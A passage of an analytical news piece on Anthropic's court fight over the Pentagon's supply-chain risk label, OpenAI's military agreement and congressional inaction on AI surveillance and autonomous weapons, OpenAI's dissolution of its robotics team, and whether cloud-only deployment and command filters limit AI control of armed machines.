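| Next step | Permanent injunction | Anthropic asked for a rehearing, 13 October |

In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's only official justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, written after two of the three challenged measures. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any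 other "black box" AI model.

The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that had been hostile in the press. Lin did not believe anyone really feared sabotage. She cited Hegseth's contradictory threats before the designation and the Pentagon's continued negotiations after it, and noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

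Lin held that the measures violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that Hegseth had no authority to tell military contractors to stop all business with the company. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, so she did not order it to resume buying from Anthropic.

The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the procurement law or the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. He thought it was Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court found "ample support" for the label.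 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

Soon after Lin's ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was not necessarily defying her, because the second designation was still in force, although the Washington Examiner's headline, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, could suggest that he was.

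Before ending its agreement over a breach, OpenAI would have to consider how the Pentagon might respond, and the two rulings offer conflicting guidance. Lin's decision suggests that the government cannot lawfully punish a supplier for publicly criticizing how the government uses AI, but the Washington decision suggests that courts will defer heavily to officials who describe the same dispute as a security risk. Anthropic told Lin's court that reinstating the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. A company facing such a loss might well overlook a questionable search of purchased phone records.

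Lin's order also describes a meeting with Hegseth on 24 February that bears on the history of OpenAI's agreement. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her account. She said Hegseth told them he had many other suppliers who had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. He did not name OpenAI, and he had a reason to exaggerate during a negotiation. But the Pentagon was already talking to OpenAI about classified work, and the first known record of Altman adopting the same limits is a memo he sent his staff two days later. If Hegseth was right, OpenAI raised the issues with the Pentagon very late, which would support Kalinowski's view that they got too little deliberation.

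Another detail supports OpenAI's claim that it has more monitoring than Anthropic had. The version of Claude that the military used gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the software could not block anything.

### Congress has not settled either question

In its July post, OpenAI says elected governments should answer the hardest questions about military AI, and that it supports legislation on "some of the highest-risk military uses", including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It does not name a bill.

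By early December, there were no public reports that Congress had addressed either of Kalinowski's concerns by passing a law that requires a court's approval before the military uses AI to search data on Americans, or a person's approval before a weapon kills. Its legislation on waivers of the Pentagon's weapons review is about notifying Congress, which lets Congress object but doesn't stop the weapon.

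The House and Senate would have to agree on one text of the next annual defence bill before its AI provisions could become law. Even the Senate's stricter version might change little, because it relies on the same undefined word, "appropriate", as the Pentagon's directive. Unless Congress defined the word, a weapon that satisfies the directive would probably satisfy the new law too. OpenAI's July text at least lists what a person has to decide (the type of target, the time and the area), and lawmakers could borrow that list. To get closer to the plainest meaning of Kalinowski's phrase, they would have to require a person to approve each strike, with an exception for ships and bases under missile attack.

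A statute would still have advantages over a contract, even if the wording were similar. It would bind all the Pentagon's suppliers, so no company could win work by offering looser terms. The Pentagon and OpenAI could not change it between themselves over a weekend. Members of Congress, unlike OpenAI's customers and most of its employees, could also ask for classified briefings on whether the military was obeying it.

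If lawmakers restored the lapsed Section 702 with a warrant requirement, judges would have to approve searches for Americans' messages, but purchased phone records would be unaffected unless lawmakers added a separate rule.

OpenAI's support for legislation is consistent with Altman's argument that a private company should not decide such matters. A sceptic could reply that the company signed the agreement before asking for a law. The principles say that in some cases legal frameworks "may need to change before deployment is appropriate". OpenAI has not said whether it considered applying that rule to purchased data on Americans, a well-known gap in the law.

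### OpenAI breaks up the robotics team

On 13 November Shao reported that OpenAI had disbanded its separate robotics team, Kalinowski's old division, eight months after she left. The company confirmed the report. The robotics researchers moved to the main research organization under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware groups, whose work includes the kind Kalinowski had led, moved to the product organization under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

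OpenAI denied that it was giving up on robots. A spokesperson said robotics remained a core part of its long-term plans and that the change was meant to speed up the work. One employee called the change a merger. The company is still developing a humanoid robot, which Altman hopes to unveil in 2027. The change seems to have been sudden, because OpenAI had registered a booth at a large robotics conference in Austin that week, and Shao found it empty.

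The company's reason was that its researchers had dropped their plan to build on video models such as Sora after finding that general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be applied to robots directly. Shao wrote that researchers had seen surprising performance when they used GPT-6 Astra to carry out some tasks with robots. Guanya Shi, who teaches robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, read the reorganization as a sign that OpenAI no longer regards robotics as "a special problem". A general model already powers specialized tools for programmers and lawyers, and robots would be another use for it.

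This is a big departure from training a model on recordings of people steering robot arms. A general model already knows a good deal about toasters and bread from text and pictures, so it can use a robot in roughly the way it uses a computer program. A simple arrangement works like this:

1. Engineers give the model a description of the commands the robot accepts, such as moving the gripper to a position or closing it.
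2. The robot sends the model a camera image and its current position.
3. The model chooses a command.
4. A small program on the robot turns the command into motor movements and keeps the arm steady.
5. The robot sends a new image, and the model corrects any mistake.

The model can be quite slow, because the program on the robot handles everything that has to happen quickly. For example, the model might give one command a second while the robot adjusts its motors 500 times a second. One command a second is enough for loading a toaster but not for catching a ball.

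Money may have mattered too. Shao reported that OpenAI was under pressure to cut costs, with an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter and a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff the year before to abandon "side quests", and the company had since given up Sora to free computing power. The technical and financial explanations are hard to separate, since the original robotics plan depended on the kind of model that OpenAI stopped paying for. The results with GPT-6 Astra could be real and also suit OpenAI's need to save money.

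No published account links the reorganization to Kalinowski's resignation. Her departure may have made the merger easier, since OpenAI said in March that it did not plan to replace her and a group without its own senior leader is easier to merge into another. But this is speculation, and the company's stated reason rests on a model's capabilities, which her departure did not affect.

### What this means for the cloud-only safeguard

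OpenAI did not discuss weapons when it explained the reorganization, so the connection with the Pentagon agreement is an inference. In February the company argued that cloud-only deployment ruled out fully autonomous weapons. It now says its general models can control robots directly. Models of that size ordinarily run in data centres and connect to the robot over a network.

If GPT-6 Astra can move a robot arm from a distance, then running a model in the cloud does not by itself prevent it from controlling a machine. The argument that it does was already weak for slow drones and fixed targets. In February, OpenAI could at least have said that its language models were not made to operate machines, but it can hardly say so now.

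Performing "some robotic tasks" in a laboratory doesn't show that a model can fly a drone in a war, where an enemy jams radio links and tries to fool the camera. Nothing published suggests that the Pentagon has connected an OpenAI model to a weapon.

Running a model in the cloud may now be more useful for checking what it does. If a model steers a machine from a data centre, every image and command passes through computers where OpenAI says it runs its own filters. Filters are better suited to checking these commands than to judging whether a court approved a table of phone locations. Engineers have to list the commands a machine accepts before a model can use it, so software could look for a command such as "release weapon" and refuse to connect. OpenAI could add a sentence to the contract forbidding any connection that lets a model give commands to an armed machine, but the published extracts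 contain no such rule. The rule also wouldn't cover a model that only suggests targets to an officer, which is the more likely use for now.

### Kalinowski since March

Kalinowski has kept a fairly low profile since leaving, apart from the podcast interview in May. She kept her seat on Axon's board, but no new employer appears to have been publicly reported by early December. She also does not appear to have commented publicly on the July principles, which used her phrase about human authorization, or on the end of the team she helped build.
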